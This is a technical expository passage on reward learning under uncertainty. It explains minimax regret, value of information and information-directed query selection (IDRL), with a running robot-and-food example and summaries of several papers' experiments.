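The apple question at least halves the regret, whichever way the person answers. The corn question barely lowers it, because the corn's interval was already narrow. Questions about the cherry and the pear don't change the regret, because their values still have no effect on the gap.

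This holds because the robot knows a separate interval for each item. If it also knew that this person values a pear exactly twice as much as an apple, asking about the pear would tell it as much about the apple as asking about the apple itself, even though the pear's reward doesn't directly affect the decision.

### Finding the adversary's best reply

With two routes the adversary's options fit on one line. In a larger MDP there are too many policies and rewards to list, so Regan and Boutilier restate the problem: find visit frequencies $f$ and the smallest number $\delta$ such that

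$$\langle g - f,\, r\rangle \le \delta \quad \text{for every policy's frequencies } g \text{ and every feasible } r.$$

This is a linear program with infinitely many constraints, but nearly all of them have no effect on the solution. Constraint generation therefore keeps only a short list of constraints, each pairing a reward with the best policy under it. The first step finds the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over the list. The second searches the whole feasible set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret, along with the best policy under that reward. If this regret is no higher than the worst case on the list, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new pair to the list and repeats both steps.

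In the food world the algorithm needs only two constraints. It starts with route 2, and the adversary picks a reward of 0.9 for the apple and 0.4 for the corn, which gives a regret of 0.5. The best policy against that reward alone is route 1, so the adversary then picks 0.2 and 0.6, for a regret of 0.4. The best policy against both rewards takes route 1 with probability 5/9, and its expected regret is at most 2/9 under any feasible reward. The algorithm can treat this mixture like any other policy, because any weighted average of policies' visit frequencies is itself the visit frequencies of some policy.

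Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works backwards one time step at a time. It fails here because it would let the adversary choose a new reward at each step, even though the person's tastes stay the same throughout the trip.

### Asking about bounds

The algorithm also provides a way to choose questions. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", with $b$ at the midpoint of the current interval, so that either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, but the same question can be posed as a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble on two others.

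They compare two rules for choosing the state-action pair to ask about. The first picks the pair with the widest interval, whose width they write as $\Delta(s,a)$. The second, which they call the current-solution rule, weights each width by how often the relevant policies go there. If $f$ is the minimax policy's visit frequency and $g$ is that of the adversary's policy, it picks the pair with the largest value of

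$$\max\{f(s,a),\; g(s,a)\}\cdot \Delta(s,a).$$

If neither policy ever visits a state-action pair, its reward cannot affect the current regret, so a question about it would be wasted.

Regan and Boutilier first tried the rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions, so each MDP had 50 unknown rewards. With the current-solution rule, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 queries on average, or fewer than two per reward. The true regret was close to zero after fewer than 50 queries. The remaining queries were needed only to prove that the policy was good, which matters to a designer who cannot see the true reward.

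Under the current-solution rule, the intervals together still had 67.8 per cent of their original width at the end, against 15.6 per cent under the rule that always halves the widest interval. Halving the widest interval reduced uncertainty about the reward far more but lowered regret more slowly. The current-solution rule led to no questions about most pairs and as many as eight about a few. After the first few rounds, policies chosen by minimax regret even had better worst-case values than policies chosen by maximin, because the questions asked were more useful.

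The second test concerned a small data centre that divides three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changes. It has 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. No person has to answer the queries, but each one requires heavy simulation to calculate what an allocation is worth to a server. After 200 queries, both maximum and true regret were almost zero. The queries had covered 106.5 different pairs on average, about 12 per cent of the total. When maximin policies guided the same query rule, the queries covered just over 68 per cent.

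The rule can choose a question that doesn't help, as the food world shows. If the robot knows only that the cherry is worth between 0 and 1, the cherry's score is 1 × 1 = 1, since both policies always collect it. The apple's score is at most 1 × 0.7, so the robot would ask about the cherry first, even though the answer cannot help. The rule already filters out pears, because no policy reaches them. Weighting the widths by the difference between $f$ and $g$ would also filter out cherries, because every policy reaches them equally often.

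Two assumptions make these results look better than they would in a real deployment. The simulated users never answered wrongly, and with hard bounds one wrong answer permanently excludes the true reward. The users also judged each immediate reward in isolation. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that a real person may call a state good because of the states it leads to, in which case the answer reflects long-run value instead of immediate reward.

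### What it costs to compute

The master step takes little computation, but the search for the adversary's best reply takes much more because it needs a binary variable for every state-action pair. Exact computation was feasible only for small MDPs. Letting these variables take fractional values made the search much faster and kept the average error well under 10 per cent, but the algorithm was no longer guaranteed to converge. Xu and Mannor had shown in 2009 that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast in every case.

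Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, avoid much of the work by computing the candidate policies in advance. Each candidate is optimal for at least one feasible reward, and the adversary never needs to consider any other policy. Given the full list, the search requires solving one small linear program per candidate.

The number of candidates then matters, and it depends mainly on the number of unknowns in the reward. With four unknowns, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of candidates only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states, increasing the number of unknowns from two to eight raised it from about 2 to 6,116, and listing the candidates for eight unknowns took 22 hours on average. A large environment is therefore manageable if the reward depends on a few features, but even a small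 one becomes hard if every state and action has its own unrelated reward.

A partial list of candidates is often enough. In MDPs with 256 states and six unknowns, 500 candidates brought the error in minimax regret below 2 per cent. Producing them took under two hours, but the system can do that before it meets the user, and each later computation took less than half a second. Regan and Boutilier also prove that if using only the partial list never understates the best achievable return by more than $\epsilon$, the resulting policy's maximum regret is within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible. Answers to queries also shrink the feasible set, which eliminates candidates and makes the computation easier as the conversation goes on.

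### Comparing two behaviours at a time

Each bound query covers only one reward, but the decision depends on how rewards add up. In the food world, one correct answer to "Would you prefer route 1 or route 2?" reduces the regret to zero, whereas the apple question can leave a regret of 0.11. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, build a query method for path-planning robots on such comparisons.

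In their model a path $P$ has a list of features $\phi(P)$, such as speed or distance from other cars, and the user has a hidden weight for each. The cost of the path is the weighted sum $c(P, w) = \phi(P)\,w$. They measure regret as a ratio. If $P$ is the best path under weights $w^P$, its regret when the user's true weights are $w^Q$ is

$$\rho(w^P, w^Q) = \frac{c(P, w^Q)}{\min_{P'} c(P', w^Q)},$$

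so a value of 1.3 means that the path costs the user 30 per cent more than necessary. The robot then shows the two paths for which $\rho(w^P, w^Q) + \rho(w^Q, w^P)$ is largest, after multiplying by how probable both sets of weights are in light of earlier answers. These are two plausible paths that would be very bad substitutes for each other, and whichever one the user rejects, the robot has made a potentially costly mistake less likely. The probabilities also mean that one wrong answer does not rule anything out for good.

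Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with an information method, which selects the questions most informative about the weights. The simulated users made more mistakes when the two paths were more alike. In a driving task with four features, the two methods produced equally good paths after ten questions, though the information method estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, the information method's median path was still about 5 per cent worse than the best one after ten questions, while the regret method's errors were close to zero after eight. In a third task, a robot crossed a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. The regret method found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions, although both methods estimated the weights equally poorly.

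The regret method's questions were also easier, at least for simulated users. In the first driving task, these users answered correctly with an average probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for the rival method. The regret method asks about paths that would be bad substitutes for each other. Such paths differ a lot in cost, which makes them easy to compare, although the method does not aim for easy questions. Wilde and colleagues had not yet tested it with real people.

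They also tested whether learned weights that do well in one situation do well in others. When they moved the other car, the error in path cost in the original situation had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in the new ones, while the error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. But when they gave the robot in the building a new start and goal, neither measure predicted the error on the new task. Speed and lane position matter on every road, while the penalty for crossing a particular room matters only on trips that might cross it. Regret on one task therefore predicts regret on other tasks well only if they depend on the same features, and choosing questions by regret doesn't ensure that they do.

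### Other uses, other losses

Lazzati and Metelli extend this reasoning from choosing a policy to any use of the reward. They define a use by a set $X$ of things one could deploy and a loss function $\mathcal{L}(r, x)$, which is the loss from deploying $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. For planning, $X$ contains policies and the loss is regret. For measuring how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, $X$ contains numbers and the loss is the distance from the true difference in return. For learning the reward itself, $X$ contains reward functions and the loss is some distance from the true reward.

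Most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary feasible reward and then act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli instead deploy the $x$ with the smallest worst-case loss, and they call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the use:

$$\mathcal{I} = \min_{x \in X}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\, \mathcal{L}(r, x).$$

For planning, this is minimax regret. When it is zero, one object is ideal under every feasible reward, and the use is safe. When it is small but positive, as in the coin-toss example with $x$ close to 0.5, the use fails the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues, but the designer may still be willing to go ahead.

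The same data can be informative for one use but not for another. Before the person is asked anything, the best estimate of the gap between apple and corn is the midpoint of its range, 0.05, which can be wrong by up to 0.45. If she then says that the apple is worth at least 0.55, the range shrinks to between −0.05 and 0.5. The minimax regret of choosing a route falls from 0.22 to 0.05, while the worst-case error in measuring her preference falls only from 0.45 to 0.275.

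Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm Rob-ReL handles this second use, measuring the strength of a preference between two policies. It accepts demonstrations by people who come within a stated margin of optimal behaviour, comparisons of single trajectories and comparisons of whole policies. Each piece of feedback restricts the reward in a way that keeps the feasible set convex, that is, without dents or holes. Finding the smallest and largest possible difference in return, $m$ and $M$, is then tractable. The algorithm outputs the midpoint, and half the width of the range is its worst-case error:

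$$\hat{x} = \frac{M + m}{2}, \qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{M - m}{2}.$$

It finds $m$ by repeatedly adjusting a trial reward to lower the difference, while raising a penalty on each piece of feedback that the trial reward violates. It finds $M$ the same way, except that it adjusts the trial reward to raise the difference. It estimates the policies from recorded behaviour. For demonstrations, it also estimates the dynamics from exploration.

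The theorem guarantees that, with probability $1-\delta$, the true error exceeds $\mathcal{I}$ by at most $\epsilon$ and the algorithm's estimate of $\mathcal{I}$ is within $\epsilon$ of the right value. The data and computing steps required grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the length of the task and $1/\epsilon$. The theorem assumes that some reward satisfies every piece of feedback with some slack. This rules out treating a demonstrator as perfectly optimal, because no reward can make her better than optimal. The designer has to allow her some margin of error, and a larger margin leaves a larger feasible set.

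In their small illustrative experiment, an imaginary woman, Alice, travels along a three-lane road for five steps and values the balls, squares and triangles on it at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL bounded the difference between −0.62 and 1.02 and output the midpoint, 0.2, which has a worst-case error of 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The algorithm also received the exact policies and dynamics, so the experiment did not test how it performs with limited data.

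Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing further feedback by the comparison in the table above, which selects the question whose least helpful answer lowers the uninformativeness most. If no more feedback is available, a designer can lower the uninformativeness by assuming more about the person, for instance that she comes within 1 per cent of the optimum rather than within 10. They warn that this replaces a measurable error with an unmeasurable one. A low worst-case loss is reassuring only if the assumptions behind the feasible set are credible.

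### A reward that fits no one

A designer often wants to hand over a reward function and leave the planning to someone else. Lazzati and Metelli show that the best reward to hand over need not be feasible, even though the true reward must be.

Take three actions and two feasible rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feasible reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second feasible reward | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
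| Reward to hand over | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A planner with the first reward takes action 1 and loses 1 if the second reward is true, while a planner with the second reward takes action 2 and loses 1 if the first is true. A planner with the reward in the last row takes action 3 and loses 0.5 in either case. Adding every weighted average of the two feasible rewards to the set does not help, because action 1 or action 2 is worth at least 0.5 under any such average, so action 3 is never the only best action.

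The Chebyshev centre of a set is the point that minimises the greatest distance to any point in the set, and it can lie outside the set. Where the loss behaves like an ordinary distance, choosing the Chebyshev centre of the feasible rewards can at most halve the worst-case loss compared with choosing an arbitrary feasible reward. The gain can be far larger for planning. If an expert behaves optimally, a constant reward is feasible, but every policy is optimal under it, so a planner that receives it may do anything. A reward that makes only the expert's policy optimal has zero worst-case regret in the same environment.

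A reward chosen this way directs a planner but no longer estimates what anyone wants. The last row of the table ranks action 3 above both others, although no feasible reward does. Anyone who later used this reward to predict the person's choices would be wrong under either hypothesis.

### When the worst case is too cautious

Minimax regret requires no probabilities, which is both its main attraction and its main weakness. Suppose the robot cannot rule out that the apple is worth −5, because the person might be allergic. The gap now lies between −5.6 and 0.5, and the minimax policy takes route 1 only 8 per cent of the time, whether the chance of an allergy is one in a hundred or one in a million. Suppose also that the apple is worth 0.55 on average if the person is not allergic, and the corn 0.5. A robot that minimises average regret would then take route 2 if the chance of an allergy were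 one in a hundred, and route 1 if it were one in a thousand. The probability should affect the choice here, though the robot should first ask about allergies.

The result can also depend on options that the robot rejects. Suppose a third route opens, with the cherry and a plum worth between 0 and 1, and the robot must choose a fixed route. The maximum regrets of routes 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. The robot switches from route 1 to route 2 because the plum raises the possible regret on each route by a different amount. It has learned nothing new about apples or corn, and it still rejects the route with the plum. Whether this switch is irrational is an old dispute. A defender can reply that regret compares an outcome with what was possible, so a change in what is possible should count.

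Demonstrations alone leave the set of feasible rewards unbounded. If a reward fits an optimal expert, doubling it gives another reward that fits and doubles every policy's regret. In a new environment, the worst-case regret of every policy may therefore be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that a designer has to impose limits, such as requiring each reward to lie between −1 and 1, and that nobody knows how the shape of these limits biases the chosen policy.

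### Planning with the average reward

Their alternative is to minimise regret averaged over the feasible rewards. This turns out to be an ordinary planning problem. If $w(r)$ is the weight of each reward, with the weights summing to one, the average regret of a policy is

$$\int w(r)\Big[\max_{\pi'}\langle f^{\pi'}, r\rangle - \langle f^{\pi}, r\rangle\Big]\,dr = \text{constant} - \Big\langle f^{\pi},\, \int w(r)\, r\, dr\Big\rangle.$$

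The first term does not depend on the policy. In the second, averaging the policy's value over the rewards gives its value under the average reward, or centroid. So the best policy is optimal for the centroid.

With equal weight on all values in the original intervals, an apple is worth 0.55 on average and corn 0.5, so the robot always takes route 1. This gives an average regret of 0.067 and a worst-case regret of 0.4, compared with 0.089 and 0.22 for the 5/9 mixture. The choice between them depends on whether the person would accept 0.022 more average regret to lower the worst-case regret.

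Regan and Boutilier write that minimax decisions are often easier to compute than decisions that maximise expected value. The opposite is true for a robot that already has the average reward, since it only has to solve one ordinary MDP. Computing that average is usually the hard part, because the feasible set can have a complicated shape.

Lazzati and Metelli remove this difficulty for learning from demonstrations, but first they have to choose the weights. Equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1 look neutral, yet in some environments a larger part of that cube makes one policy optimal than another, so the learner expects some behaviour before seeing any. They replace the cube with a region, adapted to the environment and the model of the expert, in which every policy the expert might demonstrate gets an equal share. The centroid then has a simple formula for each of the three standard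 kinds of expert, up to rescaling:

| Expert | Reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 if the expert takes $a$ in $s$, and 0 if she takes another action there |
| Maximum-entropy | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) - \log \max_{a'} \pi_E(a' \mid s)$ |

A learner can estimate all of these from recorded demonstrations without knowing the dynamics. If the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, the learner recovers the exact centroid once the recordings include every state she visits. If the model of the expert is right, a policy planned with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for her true reward.

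In a new environment, the formulas amount to imitation. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a 10-by-10 grid where the effect of every arrow was reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies steered the agent back toward places the expert had been and repeated her actions there. This is a reasonable guess for a learner that knows nothing else, but it does not separate her goals from her methods. If the expert walked around a wall to reach an apple and the wall later disappears, the centroid still rewards each step of the detour, and a robot that plans with it has no reason to take the shortcut.

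## Choosing queries by what they reveal about the decision

A robot that plans with an average reward needs a probability for each set of preferences the person might have. It can also use those probabilities to calculate the expected value of a question before asking it. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) used this idea in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* to advise patients, who cannot be expected to spend hours answering questions about hypothetical outcomes.

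### What a question is worth

The value of information of a question $q$ is the return the agent expects if it hears the answer $y$ before choosing a policy, minus the return it expects if it chooses now:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \sum_y \Pr(y)\,\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)\mid y] \;-\; \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)].$$

If the agent would choose the same policy after every possible answer, the two terms are equal and the question is worth nothing.

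Suppose again that the apple is worth between 0.2 and 0.9 and the corn between 0.4 and 0.6, with all values equally likely. If the robot asks nothing, it takes route 1, which has an average regret of 0.067.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Route after "yes" | Route after "no" | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple at least 0.5? | 4/7 | 1 | 2 | 0.064 |
| Apple at least 0.55? | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 0.063 |
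| Corn at least 0.5? | 1/2 | tie | 1 | 0 |
| Corn at least 0.55? | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Anything about cherry or pear | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best question removes all but 0.002 of the average regret. Its threshold is 0.5, the corn's average value, which is the point at which the robot would switch routes. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best threshold always lies at a point where two strategies have equal expected value, so a system has to check only a limited number of thresholds. Asking instead whether the corn itself is worth at least 0.5 slightly lowers the worst-case regret but does not reduce the average regret, because the robot gains nothing by switching routes after either answer.

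Chajewska and colleagues used prenatal diagnosis as their test case. A pregnant woman can have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither, and then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one is more accurate and available earlier. Doctors had been recommending testing to all women over 35, but Chajewska and colleagues found that the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Their model has 108 outcomes, and the standard way to value one of them is to offer the patient a series of gambles until she is indifferent between the gamble and the outcome.

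The system uses earlier patients' preferences to form a probability distribution over a new patient's preferences. In each round, it finds the best strategy for her average preferences. It then samples possible preferences from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each sample, and averages how much she would lose by following the first strategy instead. If this expected loss is below a chosen threshold, it stops. Otherwise, it asks the question with the highest value of information.

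Chajewska and colleagues tested the system on the recorded preferences of 51 women, on a scale where the worst outcome counts 0 and the best counts 1. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter one, it needed 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. But the threshold limits only the expected loss, and the largest loss for any woman was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one. Like Regan and Boutilier's method, the system cannot recover from a wrong answer, but its questions make errors less likely. The first gamble was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would be indifferent, and people answer most reliably when a gamble is far from that point.

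The rule looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. Suppose the apple is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.9, and the corn 0.2 or 0.6. The apple is worth 0.7 on average and the corn 0.4, so the robot takes route 1. It would still take route 1 if it learned only that the apple is worth 0.5, or only that the corn is worth 0.6, so each question alone has a value of zero. Asking both has a value of 0.025, because a quarter of the time the robot would discover that the corn is better by 0.1.

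### Information about the reward and information about the choice

A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty about the reward the most. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe this as the state of the art in choosing comparisons. The score is the information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty from hearing the answer, with uncertainty measured as entropy. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a quantity with a normal distribution, the gain depends only on how much the answer shrinks the variance:

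$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\text{variance before}}{\text{variance after}}.$$

Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1, and the person rates foods with a noise variance of 0.25. One rating reduces the variance of that food's value to

$$\frac{1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.2,$$

for a gain of $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.80$ nats. This is the same for all four foods, so a learner that maximises information about the reward has no reason to prefer the apple to the pear.

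To decide, the robot needs the difference between apple and corn, which has variance $1 + 1 = 2$. Rating the apple reduces this variance to $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$, a gain of $\tfrac12\ln(2/1.2) = 0.26$. Rating the cherry or the pear leaves the variance at 2, a gain of zero. If the person could state the difference directly, with the same noise, the variance would fall to $2 \times 0.25/2.25 = 0.22$, a gain of 1.10.

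| Query | Nats about the whole reward | Nats about apple minus corn |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the apple | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Rate the corn | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Rate the cherry | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rate the pear | 0.80 | 0 |
| Rate route 1 as a whole | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| State the difference, cherry minus pear | 1.10 | 0 |
| State the difference, apple minus corn | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Rating route 1 as a whole reveals half as much about the decision as rating the apple alone, even though the robot is deciding whether to take that route. The route's rating combines the apple's value with the cherry's, and the robot cannot tell which of them made it high.

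The gains also change as answers come in. After one rating of the apple, a second would add only 0.04 nats about the decision, while a rating of the corn would add 0.55, so the robot asks about each of the two foods once. The direct comparison still gives more information than both ratings together (1.10 nats versus 0.80), but only if the person says how much better one food is. With the same noise, an answer of just "apple" or "corn" would give about 0.45 nats, and no answer with only two options can give more than $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

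Ellis and colleagues make the same criticism of information gain when the learned reward is used for more than one decision. Even a learner that has to compare any two behaviours should give less weight to a parameter that affects only a few of them, but the usual information gain counts uncertainty about every parameter equally.

### How Information Directed Reward Learning picks a query

Lindner and colleagues turn the last column of the table into an algorithm, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL). It works in a loop:

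1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions. In the exact version this is a Gaussian process, a model that treats all the rewards as jointly normal and lets similar states have similar rewards.
2. Sample several reward functions from the distribution and train a policy for each. These are the candidate policies, the ones that could still turn out to be optimal. Picking options in this way is known as Thompson sampling.
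3. For each pair of candidates, calculate how uncertain the difference in their returns is, and take the pair with the most uncertain difference.
4. For each available query, calculate how much its answer would reveal about that difference, and ask the query that would reveal the most.
5. Update the distribution with the answer and start again. After the last query, train a final policy on the average reward.

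The third and fourth steps need only the visit frequencies and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the rewards, which records how uncertain each reward is and how they vary together. With $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$, the variance of the difference in return is

$$\text{Var}\big[G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)\big] = v^\top \Sigma\, v.$$

In the food world, this gives the variance of 2 found above. When beliefs and noise are normally distributed, the variance after a query doesn't depend on the person's answer, so the algorithm can score every query in advance.

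Because $\Sigma$ includes correlations, the method also counts indirect evidence. If the robot believed the values of pears and apples had a correlation of 0.9, rating the pear would yield 0.20 nats of information about the decision, nearly as much as rating the apple.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons not to choose queries that maximise information about which policy is optimal. The learner would have to track a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable, and it would use queries to distinguish policies with almost the same return. By contrast, when the difference in return between two policies is highly uncertain, choosing the wrong one could lead to a much lower return.

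A comparison can reveal a lot about the difference in reward even when the choice of route is already settled. Suppose the robot believes the apple's reward is 10 higher than the corn's on average, with the same variances as before. The comparison would still reveal 1.10 nats about the difference, but practically no answer could change the route. The second step of the loop prevents this wasted query. The chance that corn is better is about one in a trillion, so virtually every sampled reward leads to route 1, and route 2 never becomes a candidate. The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of the candidates, and producing them also takes the most computation.

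The method has an advantage over the one-step value of information. In the example where neither question alone could change the route, learning the apple's value still gives 0.35 nats of information about the difference, so the robot would ask about the apple. The corn question would then become useful.

### What IDRL gained, and at what cost

In all the experiments, a program answered the queries using a reward function hidden from the learner. Lindner and colleagues compared their method mainly with random queries, queries that maximise information about the reward, and queries about states that might have a higher reward than any seen so far. Where possible, they also tested Wilde and colleagues' maximum-regret method and a method that selects the query that would change the current policy most.

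In 10-by-10 grid worlds with random walls and objects, IDRL found better policies than the other methods when queries were few, whether the queries were for ratings or comparisons. The method that selects queries for the largest change in the policy also did worse than IDRL, since a large change need not be an improvement. In a driving simulator, IDRL again did best, but only slightly better than information gain on the reward. That environment is simple and its reward has few features, so less of the reward was irrelevant.

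The clearest result came from a task in which a simulated robot has to move forward along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner asks for ratings of short clips of behaviour. The table gives the regret after 20 queries for a swimming robot and a four-legged "ant", with approximate computing times.

| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 11.8 | 15 | 2–3 hours |
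| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 | 2–3 hours |
| Expected improvement on the reward | 12.0 | 17.5 | 2–3 hours |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 | 40 hours |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 | 20 hours (swimmer), 10 hours (ant) |

Choosing queries to maximise information about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. The information-maximising queries covered the whole corridor, including stretches the current policy never reached. IDRL's queries first covered clips near the starting point, then clips farther along as the policy learned to move. Its learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

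Much of the benefit disappears if the candidates aren't updated as answers arrive, as the last row shows. About 37 hours of extra computation is reasonable if the 20 answers come from a specialist whose time is scarce, but not if anybody can rate a clip in a few seconds. Lindner and colleagues recommend the method when saving queries matters more than saving computation.

They also built a version with a neural network as the reward model and tested it on eight standard movement tasks, using 1,400 comparisons of clips. To save time, it kept just three candidate policies and updated them regularly instead of training new ones. On average, it learned good policies faster than its rivals, but results varied by task. It was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, about equal on a two-legged walker, and worse than random queries on a few tasks, including the running "half cheetah". Each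 run took about 80 hours, compared with 20 for the other methods. Part of the variation between tasks may come from the pool of clips available for queries. Adding clips of the candidate policies' behaviour usually helped, but it made results worse on one task.

IDRL learns a reward for one environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that it may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments.

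### Letting the designer define when two rewards count as alike

A designer may want a policy for a different environment from the one in which people answer the questions. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from a simulator but will work in the real world. They also want to avoid planning during the search for questions. IDRL and the maximum-regret method both need an optimal policy for every reward they consider, and in a large problem each policy takes a long training run.

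Their method asks the designer for a function $f(w, w')$ that measures how well two rewards, with parameters $w$ and $w'$, agree on whatever matters for the use. Ideally the learner would maximise agreement with the true reward. Since it doesn't know the true reward, it lets each reward that is still plausible play that part in turn, and looks for the query $Q$ whose answer will leave plausible rewards in close agreement with one another:

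$$\max_Q \;\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\,P(q \mid Q, w')\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w''}\big[P(q \mid Q, w'')\big]}.$$

Here $q$ runs over the possible answers, and $w$, $w'$ and $w''$ are independent draws from the current beliefs. The two probabilities in the numerator give most weight to pairs of rewards that would both lead the person to answer $q$. The denominator is the overall probability of that answer. The whole sum is the expected agreement between two rewards drawn from the learner's beliefs after the answer. The learner can estimate it with one set of samples from its current beliefs, so it does not have to work out new beliefs for every question it considers.

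Suppose a robot in the food world has four equally likely hypotheses: the apple is better or worse than the corn, and the pear's value is high or low. Let $f$ be 1 if the same route is best under two rewards and 0 otherwise, and suppose the person answers without error. After a question about the apple and corn, the same route is best under all the remaining rewards, so the score is 1. After a question about the pear, the remaining rewards still differ on whether the apple is better than the corn. Two rewards drawn at random from them have the same best route half the time, so the score is 0.5. Each question yields one bit about the reward, so ordinary information gain ranks them equally. If the robot were going to work in a house where it could reach the pear, the designer would use a different $f$, and the pear question would be more useful.

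Ellis and colleagues try three versions of $f$:

- Log-likelihood. Two rewards are alike if each one gives high probability to the answers that the other predicts, over a list of comparisons.
- EPIC distance, a published measure of the distance between reward functions that disregards potential shaping and positive scaling.
- $\rho$-projection distance. For a list of behaviours, each reward is turned into a set of choice probabilities, which rise exponentially with each behaviour's return, and the measure is the distance between the two sets.

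For the first and third, the designer should draw the list from the place where the reward will be used, though the questions can come from elsewhere. Ordinary information gain is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigns to $w$ itself.

The score measures the value of only the next question, as Chajewska and colleagues' score does. For some choices of $f$, a theorem guarantees that asking the highest-scoring question each time achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the improvement that an ideal plan could. The theorem requires, roughly, that answers have diminishing returns. Ellis and colleagues note that the usual scores in reward learning don't meet this condition. It also fails in the food world, where the second rating was worth twice as much as the first.

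### Three tests away from the training ground

The first experiment used artificial behaviours with 15 features. In the domain where the questions came from, every feature varied smoothly around zero. In the domain where the reward would be used, ten of the features were always close to either 1 or −1. Over 50 randomly chosen true rewards, log-likelihood and $\rho$-projection queries both led to much better agreement in the second domain than information gain did. Each also scored best on its own measure, as the theory predicts.

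In the second, a simulated robot arm had to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a different make, a Jaco. The reward was the negative distance between the spoon and an unknown position, which is not a weighted sum of features. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures.

The third experiment used comments from two Reddit forums. The learner asked which of two comments on a veterinary forum was better written, and Ellis and colleagues tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. The reward's features included estimates of sentiment and offensiveness, several readability formulas, and relevance to the original post. Both versions that they could apply beat information gain again. But with more than a few queries, log-likelihood queries also beat $\rho$-projection queries on the $\rho$-projection measure,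 contrary to the expectation that a learner should target the measure used to evaluate it. Ellis and colleagues suggest that choosing one question at a time may be the cause, or that some measures may suit some domains better. Either way, even with the right definition of "alike", choosing queries greedily to maximise it may not be the best way to achieve it.

These tests used real Reddit comments but simulated the human judgments. The "views on writing quality" were 50 random sets of weights, and a program answered the queries according to the Boltzmann model, with noise set so that about 95 per cent of answers matched the true reward. The experiments therefore show that the queries are efficient if people answer as the model assumes. They do not test whether someone's judgments about advice for pet owners follow the same weights as her judgments about philosophy, which is the harder part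 of moving a reward between domains.

### Asking while acting

All these methods finish asking before the agent starts to act. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine colleagues, argues for combining asking and acting. Shah explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office and can't be reached, and the robot doesn't know whether she would like apple, blueberry or cherry.

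If the robot must learn the reward before acting, it can either wait for Alice before starting the pie or guess the filling, and with three equally likely fillings it will guess wrong two times in three. The crust is the same for all three pies, so a better plan is to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling, and then finish the pie. A system that separates learning from acting cannot express this plan, because its later steps depend on an answer the robot doesn't have yet.

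Shah and colleagues use the assistance framework, which others had proposed. In it, a human and an agent act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the human knows. The agent chooses all its actions, including questions, to maximise that reward. It has no separate goal of learning, so it asks only when it expects the answer to improve its later actions. Learning a reward first and then acting on it is the special case in which all communication comes before all other action.

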